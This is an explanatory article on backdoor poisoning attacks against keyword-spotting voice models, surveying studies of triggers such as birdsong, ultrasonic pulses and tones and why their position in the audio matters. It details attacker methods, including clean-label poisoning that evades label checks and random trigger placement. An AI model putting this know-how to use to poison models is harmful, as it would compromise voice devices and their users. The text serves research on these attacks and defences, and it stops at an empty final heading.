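# Backdoor triggers for keyword spotting that work at any position in the audio

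## How keyword spotters listen and how a backdoor gets in

Keyword spotting means detecting any of a small set of spoken words in audio. The most familiar examples are wake words, such as "Hey Siri" or "Ok Google", which switch on a voice assistant. Other keyword spotters respond to short commands such as "stop" or "left". A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a keyword-spotting model by tampering with its training. The model works normally until a particular sound, the trigger, reaches the microphone, and then it outputs whatever the attacker chose. A researcher can put the trigger at the same point in every test recording, but someone attacking live speech can't, because nobody knows in advance when a person will start talking or where the device will cut the audio. Some triggers fail when they shift by as little as a twentieth of a second.

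A keyword spotter has to make the first detection locally, because sending all the sound around every device to a server would be expensive and bad for privacy (Warden, 2018, *Speech Commands*). It has to be small to fit on the device and to run all day without draining the battery. In the Google system described in *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (Gruenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2017), the always-on detector runs on a signal-processing chip with about 128 kilobytes of memory, of which 13 are left for the model. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over their input, are the most common choice. Garai and Samui (2025), in *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, found them in 43.9% of the recent work they surveyed.

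### From waveform to class scores

One second of someone saying "left", recorded at the usual sampling rate of 16 kHz, is a list of 16,000 numbers. The keyword spotter first cuts this waveform into short overlapping frames. *Streaming keyword spotting on mobile devices* (Rybakov, Kononenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 40-millisecond frames that start 20 milliseconds apart, so one second yields 49 frames.

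For each frame, a Fourier transform measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency. A bank of filters then pools the frequencies into a few dozen bands on the mel scale, which, like human hearing, separates low pitches more finely than high ones. The program takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. A discrete cosine transform then turns those values into a short list of numbers, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), that describes the overall shape of the spectrum. Many newer models skip this last step and use the log energies directly. The survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports that mel-based features are by far the most common in the field.

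The second of audio is now a grid, with time along one side and the coefficients along the other. A brief sound such as a click appears as a patch a few columns wide, and playing the click later moves the patch sideways. Whether the network responds the same way to the moved patch depends on its architecture and training. Convolutional filters detect the same pattern in any column, but many networks then flatten the filters' output into one long list and give each entry its own weight, so they can respond differently to an early click and a late one.

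The network outputs one score per class, and the scores sum to one. López-Espejo and colleagues describe an example model with four classes: "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. For a clip of "left", it might give the class "left" a score of 0.8 and divide the remaining 0.2 among the others. Engineers call these scores posteriors, short for posterior probabilities.

### Isolated clips and the Speech Commands dataset

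The simplest way to run a keyword spotter is to give it a recording that contains one word and take the class with the highest score. Most research on keyword backdoors does this, and most of it uses the Google Speech Commands dataset.

Warden collected the dataset through a web page that showed volunteers a word and recorded them for 1.5 seconds on their own phones and laptops. The first version, from 2017, had 64,727 clips. The second version contains 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Each clip lasts one second or less. The words include the digits, commands such as "stop", "go", "left" and "right", and unrelated words such as "bed" and "Marvin".

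People took varying amounts of time to react to the word on the screen, so the spoken word could fall anywhere in the 1.5-second recording. Warden therefore ran a program that kept only the loudest one-second stretch, which tends to put the word in the middle. As a result, nearly every word in the training clips is in roughly the same place, usually with quieter audio on both sides. Rybakov and colleagues follow common practice and vary this position slightly during training, shifting each clip by up to 100 milliseconds in either direction.

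Results on "Speech Commands" are not always comparable across papers. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) train on either ten or 30 words and discard every file shorter than a second. In *FlowMur*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) draw ten of the 35 words at random for the model under attack. Koffas and colleagues compute features on 25-millisecond frames, while the settings in *FlowMur* imply 128-millisecond frames.

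### Clips cut from live sound

A device in a kitchen doesn't receive ready-made clips. One solution is to wait for speech, cut out a single clip around it and classify that. A voice activity detector, a simple program that separates speech from silence, can find the speech, and López-Espejo and colleagues note that some systems use one to save power. Google's cascade works similarly, but its first stage is a small keyword spotter. This stage keeps roughly the last two seconds of sound in a buffer, and when it detects a keyword, it passes the buffer to a larger and more accurate model for the final decision.

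The larger model still receives one clip per utterance, as in the laboratory, but the detector now sets where the clip begins. An attacker who plays a sound across the room cannot control this, so the sound falls early in one clip and late in the next, and a clip may miss part of it.

### Continuous streams

The other solution is to classify continuously. The window is the stretch of audio the model classifies at once, often one second, and the hop is how far the window moves forward between classifications. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tests a wake-word detector on streams with a 1.5-second window and a 0.1-second hop. Rybakov and colleagues produce a new result every 20 milliseconds.

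The windows overlap so that at least one of them can contain the whole word. If each window began where the last one ended, a word could be split between two windows, and neither half might score high enough to count. But with overlap, the model may detect the same word more than once. With the settings of Kim and colleagues, a word half a second long fits whole into about ten successive windows. If the model recognised it in every one, a program that acted on each result separately would carry out the command about ten times.

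Engineers deal with this in two steps. The first is posterior smoothing, which means averaging the model's scores over successive windows or frames before deciding that a keyword was heard. If p(t) is the score of a class at step t, the smoothed score over the last L steps is

s(t) = [p(t) + p(t − 1) + … + p(t − L + 1)] / L

Suppose L is 5 and the detection threshold is 0.70. If one window scores 0.95 and the other four score 0.05, the average is 0.23 and the device does not respond. If all five score 0.80, the average is 0.80 and it does. Smoothing is meant to suppress momentary errors, but it also makes a backdoor harder to activate, since a trigger that scores high in only one window may not bring the average up to the threshold.

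The second step is a rest period, a short time after each detection when the system ignores further detections. TensorFlow's *recognize commands* (2019), example code for models of this kind, performs both steps. It averages recent scores, compares the top class with a threshold, and reports a new command only if the label has changed and enough time has passed since the last one. The sample settings in TensorFlow's *test streaming accuracy* are averaging and rest periods of 500 milliseconds each and a threshold of 0.70. Kim and colleagues use a stricter rule, merging neighbouring detections into one event and starting a new event only after the score has dropped below the threshold and at least a second has passed.

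López-Espejo and colleagues consider testing on isolated clips unrealistic, but they say that performance on clips and on continuous streams seems to be highly correlated, so a model that does better on clips will usually do better on a stream. Accuracy can still differ greatly between the two. Warden's baseline model got 88.2% of test clips right but matched only 49.0% of the spoken words in a ten-minute stream. That model is old and weak by current standards, but Rybakov and colleagues also saw accuracy fall by up to a factor of two in recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, when they stopped resetting that memory between clips. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. All of this evidence concerns ordinary words, and a backdoor trigger may behave differently.

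An audio stream has no fixed number of clips from which to calculate a false-alarm percentage, so researchers report false alarms per hour, along with the percentage of keywords missed. The uncompressed detector of Kim and colleagues raised 0.47 false alarms per hour and missed 4.51% of the wake words.

### Planting the backdoor

Poisoning means altering part of the training data so that the trained model contains a backdoor. For example, a company might train a model on 20,000 clips, 2,000 for each of ten words. An attacker takes 200 of the "left" clips, mixes a 0.1-second chirp into each, and relabels them "stop". This poisons only 1% of the data, which is a realistic share because Koffas and colleagues achieved complete success in some settings with less.

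Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors over all the clips at once. In 1,800 clips the word "left" goes with the label "left". In the other 200 the same word goes with "stop", and the one thing that sets those clips apart is the chirp. The network can fit both groups by treating the chirp as evidence for "stop" that outweighs the word itself. Once the model is in use, "left" still produces "left", but "left" with a chirp produces "stop". A buyer who tests the model on ordinary recordings will find nothing wrong. (An attacker who wanted the chirp to work on every word would more likely poison clips of several words, since the network might otherwise learn a narrower rule about "left" and the chirp together.)

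The attacker also had to decide where in each clip to put the chirp. If it starts at 0.4 seconds in all 200 clips, the model never trains on a chirp at 0.1 seconds and may or may not respond to one there. A trigger placed at the same point in every poisoned training clip is called a fixed-offset trigger.

Changing labels is risky for the attacker, because anyone who listens will hear "left" in a clip labeled "stop". For Speech Commands, Warden paid crowd workers to type the word they heard, with one worker per clip, and deleted clips whose labels did not match the answers. A similar check would catch most of the 200. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by adding the trigger only to clips that already have the target label. The attacker adds the chirp to genuine recordings of "stop", so the labels are still correct when a worker types "stop".

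Clean-label poisoning teaches the network a weaker link between the chirp and the target class, because the network can already recognise the poisoned clips from the word. To make up for this, clean-label attacks tend to poison a much larger part of the target class. A poisoning rate can be a percentage of that class or of the whole dataset, so it helps to check which is meant. In the example, a thousand poisoned clips of "stop" would be 50% of the class but only 5% of the dataset.

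The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which a careful attacker wants to keep the same as it would be without the attack. Lan and colleagues compute the attack success rate only on clips from other classes. This method is sounder because, when the target is "stop", a clip of "stop" classified as "stop" doesn't show that the trigger worked. Koffas and colleagues compute it on the entire test set, so with ten equally common words, a model with no backdoor would score around 10%. The difference hardly matters for attacks that succeed nearly every time, but it can matter for weak ones.

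Papers report the loudness of the trigger as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech relative to the power of the trigger, in decibels. A higher ratio means a quieter trigger, and at 30 decibels the speech has a thousand times the trigger's power. However, the formula of Lan and colleagues compares total energy over the clip, so a short trigger is more prominent than a long one at the same ratio. In a one-second clip, a chirp of a tenth of a second at 30 decibels has all its energy in a tenth of the clip, so its power while it plays is a hundredth of the clip's average rather than a thousandth.

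### Who the attacker is

Published attacks assume one of two kinds of attacker. The more powerful kind controls the data, the labels, the network and the training procedure. This attacker could be a company that trains models for customers, or someone who publishes a finished model for download. The customer receives the weights and may never see the training data.

The weaker kind of attacker can only contribute data. Someone else picks the network and trains it, and the attacker doesn't know the details. Koffas and colleagues argue that this is realistic because modern datasets often depend on crowdsourcing to collect and check recordings. Their attacker adds a small number of mislabelled clips. Lan and colleagues restrict the attacker further, to clips of the target class with unchanged labels, but let it gather other recordings and train separate models.

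An attacker who controls training can move the trigger each time a clip is reused, so the network may be trained on it at many thousands of positions. If the attacker can only contribute 200 files, the trigger appears at 200 positions at most, unless the victim's own training randomly shifts the audio.

Once the model is in use, both attackers have to get the trigger into the microphone while the victim is speaking, for instance by playing it from a loudspeaker. This rules out some otherwise effective triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) distinguishes attacks that embed a signal in the waveform from attacks that rely on natural properties of speech. Several attacks that rely on natural properties change the pitch or timbre of a recording. Lan and colleagues object that the attacker then needs the recording beforehand, which is impossible with live speech. An added sound doesn't require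 a recording of the victim, but it starts at a particular point in the audio.

### Writing down the position

Let x be a clip of n samples and δ a trigger of l samples, with l smaller than n. The offset τ is the time from the start of the window to the start of the trigger, counted here in samples. Lan and colleagues write the poisoned clip as Add(x, δ, τ), and the operation is plain addition. Numbering the samples from 0,

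x′(i) = x(i) + δ(i − τ) for i from τ to τ + l − 1, and x′(i) = x(i) everywhere else,

after which the program clips any value that falls outside the valid range of −1 to 1.

The trigger fits whole inside the clip when τ lies between 0 and n − l. For a one-second clip at 16 kHz, n is 16,000, and a chirp of a tenth of a second has an l of 1,600, so τ can take any of 14,401 values from 0 to 14,400. If f is the backdoored model and c the attacker's target class, the trigger is position-independent when

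f(Add(x, δ, τ)) = c for every clip x and every τ from 0 to n − l.

Lan and colleagues call this property dynamicity, and other papers speak of synchronization-free triggers. No real attack meets the condition for every clip, so in practice what matters is how the attack success rate, A(τ), varies with the offset τ. A test with the trigger always in one place measures a single value of A. A test with random placement measures the average of A over all offsets, which is more informative but can still hide a gap. An average of 95% could come from a trigger that works about equally well everywhere, or from one that always fails in the last twentieth of the allowed range and never fails elsewhere. Distinguishing the two requires the whole curve, or at least its lowest point. The condition also does not cover a trigger that the edge of the window cuts in two, which happens constantly on a stream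 but never in a test on prepared clips.

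## Triggers trained at one fixed position: a birdsong and an ultrasonic pulse

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured six points on this curve in *Audio-domain Position-independent Backdoor Attack via Unnoticeable Triggers*, in a preliminary experiment before designing their optimised trigger. They mixed a 0.1-second birdsong into 0.5% of 6,396 training clips (about 32), always starting it 0.05 seconds in. They then tested the trained model on 800 clips, with the birdsong at the training offset and at five later ones.

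| Offset in the test clips | Shift from the training offset | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | none | 98% |
| 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 4% |
| 0.2 s | 0.15 s | 1% |
| 0.3 s | 0.25 s | 2% |
| 0.4 s | 0.35 s | 4% |
| 0.5 s | 0.45 s | 5% |

Thirty-two clips are enough to plant a backdoor that works almost every time, but it fails if the birdsong starts a twentieth of a second late. The five low figures show no trend with distance from the trained position, and they are not far from what a model with no backdoor would produce. A keyword spotter that gets a tenth of its clips wrong will put one or two percent of all clips in any given wrong class, and an added birdsong probably causes a few more errors.

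The table has no measurement between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, so the width of the range in which the trigger works is unknown, but it can't be wide. Even if the birdsong works at every offset below 0.1 seconds, out of 0.9 seconds of possible offsets, an attacker who plays it at a random moment would hit the range only one time in nine. If it works only within 0.025 seconds of the training offset, the chance is one in eighteen.

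### Why a small shift defeats the trigger

For their model, Shi and colleagues cite the kind of small convolutional network from TensorFlow's introductory audio tutorial, though they used MFCCs as input and the tutorial uses spectrograms. The tutorial's network shrinks the spectrogram of a one-second clip to a 32-by-32 grid and passes it through two layers of small filters. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each two-by-two block, which leaves a grid of 14 time steps by 14 frequency steps, with the outputs of 64 filters at each point.

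Up to this point, the network processes all time steps in nearly the same way. It then flattens the grid into 12,544 numbers and feeds them to a dense layer of 128 units, each with a separate weight for every number. These about 1.6 million weights make up roughly 99% of the network's total, and each applies to a particular time step.

Let F(t, k) be the value at time step t, where k runs over all combinations of frequency step and filter. A unit in the dense layer computes

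z = b + Σₜ Σₖ w(t, k) F(t, k)

and passes z through a simple nonlinear function. Suppose the birdsong adds the pattern g(k) to the grid at time step 1. (This ignores its interaction with the speech.) Its contribution to z is Σₖ w(1, k) g(k). If the birdsong comes eight steps later, the filters produce the same pattern at step 9, and the contribution becomes Σₖ w(9, k) g(k). The pattern is the same but the weights are different.

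Training does not make those two sets of weights respond to the birdsong in the same way. Each correction to w(t, k) is proportional to F(t, k), so a sound affects only the weights at the time steps where it occurs. In the poisoned clips the birdsong always occurs near the start. The weights for step 9 are therefore trained only on speech and background noise, and any response they have to a birdsong is a by-product of that training.

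This explains the failures at 0.2 seconds and beyond better than the one at 0.1. The steps in the tutorial's grid are about 62 milliseconds apart, so a 50-millisecond shift moves the birdsong by less than one step, and part of it still falls on weights tuned to it in training. But the overlap between the old and new positions now contains the first half of the song, where in training it contained the second. Birdsong usually changes pitch as it goes, so the sound there probably no longer matches those weights. If that is the reason, a steady tone should still work after a small shift more often than a birdsong does. This is a guess, because Shi and colleagues tried only the birdsong in this test.

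Many modern networks have no flattening step. They use global average pooling, which averages each filter's output over the whole grid, and the last layer receives one number per filter. With T time steps, and leaving out frequency for simplicity, the calculation becomes

z = b + Σₖ w(k) · (1/T) Σₜ F(t, k)

Moving the pattern from step 1 to step 9 changes the order of the terms in the inner sum but not their total, so in theory a backdoor learned at one position works at every position.

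### How far the theory holds

Dense layers don't always make a network sensitive to position. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) measured how much the output of image classifiers changed when the image moved, both after the last convolutional layer and after the final dense layer. The dense layers reduced the sensitivity even more than the convolutional layers did. Training can evidently make the separate weights for each position respond alike, presumably when the same thing appears in many places in the training data. Spoken words vary in position from clip to clip, at least a little, while the birdsong never moved. That would explain how one network can recognize a late "left" and still ignore a late birdsong, although the birdsong experiment does not test this explanation.

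Global pooling does not completely remove information about position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same image patch in either the top left or the bottom right of a picture and trained a network to classify the patch's location. The network had one convolutional layer with a single filter, followed by global max pooling, which keeps only the largest response. It classified every image correctly, although it could only have guessed if pooling had removed all information about position.

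It could do so because of the edges. For example, a filter's output at each step might equal the input one step to the right. A click at step 5 then produces a response at step 4, but a click at step 1 produces none because there is no step 0. After pooling, the first click gives a positive value and the second gives zero, so the network can tell them apart. In deep networks, the effect reaches further inward with each layer. Kayhan and van Gemert found that ResNet-18, a common image network, could still classify position when the patches were 128 pixels from the nearest edge. In a standard 224-pixel image, every point is within 112 pixels of an edge.

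A spectrogram also has edges in time, and a sound that starts at 0.05 seconds is close to one of them. A backdoored keyword spotter with global pooling might therefore still learn something like "birdsong near the start", though this is an inference from images.

### A tone moved between training and test

Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) directly compared flattening and pooling in keyword spotters in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*. They placed a 7 kHz tone lasting 0.15 seconds at the beginning, middle or end of the poisoned Speech Commands clips, then tested each model with the tone at all three positions. They did this for a large and a small convolutional network, each in a flattened and a pooled version, and repeated every experiment ten times.

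The large network behaved as the theory predicts. In the flattened version, the attack succeeded only when the tone was in the same place as in training. In the pooled version, it succeeded at all three positions, wherever the tone had been in training. Of the two poisoned models, the pooled one was also slightly more accurate on clean clips (95.8% against 94.9% on ten words). A company that chose pooling for its accuracy would have no reason to suspect that it had also made fixed-offset triggers more useful to an attacker.

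The small network's results did not match the theory. With 30 words, the pooled version did not learn the backdoor, even when the tone was in the same position in training and testing. With ten words, it did better than the flattened version when the tone moved between training and testing, but worse when the tone stayed in place. The likely reason is that the pooled version is too small. Replacing the dense layer with pooling cut the network from 321,962 weights to 25,962, and the paper argues that a model this small cannot learn much from a few poisoned clips. Averaging may also have weakened the trigger directly, since a tone that fills 15% of the clip contributes to only about 15% of the terms in the average. A 20-millisecond trigger would do even worse because it would contribute to fewer terms.

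The same paper reports a failure on images. The trigger was an 8-by-8 square in the upper left corner, the lower right corner or the middle, and the pooled network reached 90% only when the training and test positions matched. The paper attributes this to the convolutional layers of deep networks discarding the spatial information before pooling. The edge effects that Kayhan and van Gemert describe could also explain it, because two of the three positions were corners. Koffas, Picek and Conti conclude that pooling alone can produce a position-independent backdoor but very rarely does, because the network has to be large enough to learn the trigger without generalising so well that it ignores a few odd examples.

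For keyword spotting, there is good evidence that flattening makes a trigger depend on its position, but the evidence that pooling removes this dependence comes from one large network. The test used only three positions, spaced about 0.4 seconds apart, so it doesn't show how the success rate changes over the first 50 milliseconds, where the birdsong failed.

Recurrent networks, a third case, apply the same weights at every time step, which should help a trigger still work when it is moved. But the network's memory already contains whatever came before the trigger, and the effect of an early trigger has to last until the network makes its decision. Neither the birdsong experiment nor the pooling experiment included a recurrent keyword spotter, so how well a moved trigger works on one is an open question.

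### Ultrasonic pulses at the beginning, middle and end

The most detailed study of trigger position in keyword spotting is the ultrasonic one, *Can You Hear It?*. Koffas and colleagues used a pure tone at 21 kHz, just above the range of human hearing. They tried eight durations, from 20 milliseconds to one second, at the beginning, middle and end of the clip. They also tried splitting the tone into five equal pulses spread across the clip. They tested two convolutional networks, with about 285,000 and six million weights, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with an attention layer that gives some moments more influence than others. They trained each configuration 15 times because training starts from random weights and the results of a single run can be misleading.

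Speech Commands is recorded at 16 kHz, so its clips can't contain frequencies above 8 kHz. Adding a 21 kHz tone required first converting every clip to 44.1 kHz. This conversion adds no high-frequency sound of its own, so in the training data the trigger was almost the only sound in its part of the spectrum. That probably made the trigger unusually easy to learn. A real microphone recording at 44.1 kHz would pick up some noise in the same band.

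The shortest pulse was still hard to learn from only a few poisoned clips. With a 20-millisecond pulse in the middle of the clip, the attack almost always worked on both convolutional networks once the attacker poisoned at least 200 clips. Triggers would have been hard to compare at such high success rates, so for the main comparison Koffas and colleagues poisoned at most 80 clips, which is 0.59% of the training data for ten words and 0.21% for 30.

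The pulse's duration had the clearest effect on the attack success rate, which rose roughly in line with duration until it approached its ceiling. Pulses of a quarter of a second or more worked well with only 20 poisoned clips. A longer pulse covers more of the frames from which the program computes its features, so the network has more to learn from.

For these long pulses, position made little difference in the convolutional networks, partly because the pulses had little room to move. A one-second pulse fills the whole one-second clip, and a 750-millisecond pulse at the beginning overlaps one at the end by half a second. Only the 250- and 500-millisecond pulses could occupy separate parts of the clip, so only their results are evidence that position matters little in these networks.

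Position mattered more for pulses of 80 milliseconds or less, and the best position differed between networks. In the small convolutional network, the pulse worked worst in the middle, where the spoken word usually is. Koffas and colleagues conclude that a trigger works better when it does not overlap with speech. In the large network, the beginning was slightly better than the other positions, and in the LSTM, the end was best. The LSTM result would fit a network that gradually loses earlier information, since a pulse at the end is the most recent input. But the attention layer can also use information from earlier moments, so this is not the only possible explanation.

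The LSTM was also generally harder to attack, even with up to 160 poisoned clips in the main comparison. Koffas and colleagues examined a model trained on 200 clips with a 20-millisecond pulse in the middle and found that its attention layer gave the pulse no special weight.

Splitting the pulse helped most in the networks where a single continuous pulse worked poorly. Splitting it worked much better in the small convolutional network and clearly better in the LSTM, but in the large convolutional network it helped only at the shortest duration. This may be because a split trigger reaches roughly three times as many frames for the same total length of sound, and some of its pulses fall outside the spoken word. The 25-millisecond frames start every 10 milliseconds, so one 20-millisecond pulse overlaps four or five of them, while five 4-millisecond pulses overlap about three each, or about fifteen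 in total. In the best cases, adding short split triggers to fewer than 0.5% of the training clips gave a success rate above 99%.

Poisoning had little effect on clean accuracy in most of these models. With 80 poisoned clips, the small convolutional network's accuracy on 30 words went from 87.6% to 87.5%. The large one's fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, but the averages behind the second figure had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the drop may not mean much.

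### Easy to learn is not the same as safe to move

The training and test positions appear to have matched in these experiments, so the results don't show that an ultrasonic trigger trained at one position works at others. *Can You Hear It?* gives one success rate for each position, but a study that moved the trigger between training and testing would need one for each pair of positions. In the later pooling paper, three of the same four researchers also say they are the first, to their knowledge, to use different triggers in training and testing. They would be unlikely to have written that if they had already done it with the ultrasonic pulse.

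Let A(τ₀, τ) be the attack success rate when the trigger has offset τ₀ in the training clips and τ in the test clips. Shi and colleagues held τ₀ at 0.05 seconds and varied τ. In the ultrasonic study, τ₀ and τ changed together, which gives A(τ₀, τ₀) at three positions. These values show which position is easiest for the network to learn. An attacker could use them to choose where to put a fixed-offset trigger, but not to predict what happens when the victim speaks a little earlier than expected.

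A(τ₀, τ₀) can be high for every position τ₀ even if the trigger fails completely whenever it is moved from τ₀. In the pooling experiment, the large flattened network learned the tone at each of the three positions but responded to it only at the position used in training. Both convolutional networks in the ultrasonic study also flatten their features, according to the layer lists in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Koffas, 2021), the master's thesis in which this work began. Short ultrasonic pulses would therefore probably fail in these networks when moved, though the study did not measure this.

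### The test on a phone

Koffas and colleagues also tested the ultrasonic attack through the air. They modified an Android example app that recognises ten words from one-second recordings, loaded the backdoored small convolutional network into it, and installed it on a Huawei P9 Lite. The app displayed any word with a score of at least 50%. They used their strongest settings, 80 poisoned clips and a one-second trigger, and played the tone from a laptop and from cheap home cinema speakers. They placed the phone right next to the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away, and repeated each test 15 times, first in silence and then while someone said words other than the target.

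| Sound source | Phone next to it | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | High success | Low success from 0.5 m |
| Home cinema speakers | Above 80% | Above 80% up to 1 m, lower at 1.5 m |

Koffas and colleagues report that the trigger worked only in silence, because at every distance the tone was quieter than a normal voice and could not override it. They add that it succeeded more often when the speaker talked quietly or was not close to the phone, so volume may be the limit. They expect an attacker with stronger equipment to do better.

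Making a device respond when nobody is speaking can still do damage, for example by unlocking something, but it is a weaker result than changing a command that someone has given, which is what the success rates on Speech Commands measure. The attack also requires a device that records at more than 42 kHz, whereas most speech recognition uses 16 kHz.

The phone test also provides little evidence about timing. A steady, unbroken tone sounds the same from any starting point, so every one-second recording made while it plays contains the full one-second trigger. This avoids the problem of position, and an inaudible sound suits it well because people in the room won't notice it playing for minutes. It doesn't help with a birdsong, which is audible and has a definite beginning and end. The test also doesn't show what would happen if a short pulse fell at an unplanned point in the recording.

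### The same weakness in images

Researchers had already found that small shifts could disable a trigger in image backdoors. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested BadNets, a method that pastes a fixed pattern onto some training images and changes their labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, and placed a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels in the lower right corner. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its original position and fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Relative to the size of the input, this shift is slightly larger than the one that disabled the birdsong. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) had reached the same conclusion about location.

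Larger disturbances stopped most attacks. Flipping each test image from left to right, which moves the square to the opposite corner, reduced the success rate from 100% to 1.1% in the network VGG-19 and 0.8% in ResNet-34. Li and colleagues also propose a defence that shrinks each image and pads it back to full size at a random position. Shrinking by two pixels reduced the success rate to 22.7% in VGG-19 and 14.9% in ResNet-34, and shrinking by four reduced it to 1.6% and 1.5%.

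Flipping and shrinking change the trigger's appearance as well as its location, so only the first experiment isolates position. Another attack in the same study serves as a control for flipping. Its trigger is symmetrical and looks the same after a flip. Its success rate in VGG-19 was 95.6% before the flip and 95.7% after it, so flipping an image does not in itself disturb a backdoor.

The ResNet-34 figures also suggest that pooling alone does not free a trigger from its position. Kayhan and van Gemert list residual networks, which include ResNet-34, among those that end in global average pooling, yet the flipped square's effect fell to 0.8%. The mirrored pattern and the corner position, where edge effects are strongest, may each account for some of the loss.

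The easiest position for learning a trigger seems to differ more between images and sound. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday objects as triggers for face recognition and found that their location was critical, because the models were most sensitive to features at the centre of the face. In the small keyword spotter, the centre of the clip was the worst place for a short pulse. The difference may be because an object worn on the face covers part of it, whereas a sound added to a word leaves the word in place to compete with the trigger.

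Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, so that the square trigger no longer stayed in one place. BadNets then kept a 100% success rate under every one of these disturbances.

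## Random placement during poisoning: a whistle and a set of clicks

An attacker can use roughly the same method for sound that Li and colleagues used for the square. The attacker adds the same trigger to every poisoned clip but draws its starting offset τ at random from 0 to n − l each time. The network then trains on the trigger early, midway and late in the window, so no single position is associated with the target label.

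Random placement gives the network fewer examples of the trigger at each position, so the attacker may need to poison more clips. Suppose an attacker poisons 200 clips with a 0.1-second chirp, and the victim trains the flattened network from TensorFlow's tutorial, which has 14 time steps. At a fixed offset, all 200 clips train the same few sets of weights. With random offsets, only about 14 chirps begin at each step. Koffas and colleagues point out that an earlier image attack with triggers of varying pattern and location needed about 30% of the training data, which they consider unrealistic.

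### Moving the trigger or moving the whole clip

People use "time shift" for two different operations. In random insertion, the attacker adds the trigger at a random offset and leaves the speech where it is. In a whole-clip shift, someone moves the finished recording a little earlier or later, speech and trigger together, and fills the gap with silence. If S_d is a shift by d samples, then

S_d(Add(x, δ, τ)) = Add(S_d(x), δ, τ + d)

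as long as the trigger stays inside the window. The trigger's offset changes by d, but so does the position of the word, and the time between them stays the same.

For example, if a chirp starts at 0.1 seconds and the word "left" starts at 0.3 seconds, shifting the whole clip 0.05 seconds later keeps the chirp 0.2 seconds ahead of the word. Random insertion could put the chirp at 0.5 seconds, on top of the word. The overlap matters because the network's input is the logarithm of the combined energy in each band, and a chirp changes those values much less over a loud vowel than over near-silence.

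Live speech involves both kinds of movement. The time between trigger and word varies because the attacker doesn't know when the person will speak, and only random insertion prepares the network for that. The whole clip also shifts, because everything in the window moves by one hop each time the window slides along the stream.

Software uses "shift" both for positioning the trigger and for moving the whole recording. In *poisoning attack backdoor audio*, an example notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, "shift" is the offset at which the program inserts the trigger. A shift of 8,000 samples starts the tone half a second into every clip, and a separate setting makes the position random. In the example keyword-spotting training script from TensorFlow (2017), the time shift moves the whole recording.

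### Can the victim's own training spread the trigger?

By default, the script shifts each training clip at random by up to 100 milliseconds, and it doesn't shift validation or test clips. Warden trained the Speech Commands baselines with this script and changed only the data URL, so the baselines used the default shift. A victim who follows the same recipe will also shift any poisoned clips in the training data.

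The training script shifts each clip by a new random amount every time it uses the clip, which produces many more offsets than the attacker supplied. It runs 18,000 training steps of 100 clips each. For the ten command words in the second version of the dataset, there are about 37,000 training clips, including silence and unknown words, so the script uses each clip about 50 times. Thirty-two poisoned clips would give about 1,600 shifted versions.

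But those versions all fall in a narrow range. If shifts go up to 100 milliseconds in either direction, a 0.1-second trigger placed at 0.4 seconds will start between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, which is 22% of the offsets at which it fits in the clip. A trigger near the edge covers a smaller range. The birdsong of Shi and colleagues, which started at 0.05 seconds, would stay whole only at offsets from 0 to 0.15 seconds, and a quarter of the shifts would cut off its beginning. The victim's training would therefore probably widen the range in which a fixed-offset trigger works, but not make the trigger position-independent. And since the word shifts with the trigger, few training examples would have the trigger over other parts of the speech.

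No published work appears to measure this effect. The birdsong experiment gives a hint, because the attack failed after a shift of only 0.05 seconds, well within the range that ordinary shifting would cover. Either Shi and colleagues trained that model without shifting the clips, or shifting did not help the trigger. The first seems more likely, in which case an attacker could time a birdsong less precisely against a model trained with the usual recipe than their result suggests. A simple test would be to train on the same poisoned clips with shifts of 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds and measure the success rate at each offset.

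### A natural sound that always starts at zero

The best evidence on random insertion comes from a modified version of an attack that uses everyday sounds as triggers. In the original attack, described in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) used rain, a whistle and a bird call, reasoning that people ignore such sounds and that some of them might activate the backdoor without the attacker's help. They added each sound to clips of ten Speech Commands words and changed the labels. The trigger always started at the first sample of the clip.

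In their main test, Xin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data with triggers that lasted the full second. The whistle worked best, succeeding more than 99.9% of the time on both a convolutional network and an LSTM. Rain reached 99.2% and 97.7%, and the bird call 99.4% and 96.1%. A trigger as long as the clip has only one possible offset, so these results can't show whether position matters. They also shortened the rain, and even 0.1 seconds of it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The shorter trigger could have been placed elsewhere in the clip, but they describe adding it only from the first sample. The ultrasonic study also uses their convolutional network. Both convolutional networks in that study flatten their features, so a short burst of rain learned at the start of the clip might well fail elsewhere.

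The attack was also tested on real recordings of people speaking over the sound of cicadas. Like the steady ultrasonic tone, a continuous drone of cicadas or rain avoids the timing problem because it is already playing when the person starts to speak. A whistle or a single bird call is brief, so its timing still matters.

Xin and colleagues also tried clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels unchanged. With about 1,000 poisoned clips (5% of the training data and roughly half of the target class), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on the convolutional network. It needed more poisoned clips to reach that rate on the LSTM. When the labels were changed, poisoning 2% of the training data had been enough for 90% success on both networks.

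### The whistle at fixed and random offsets

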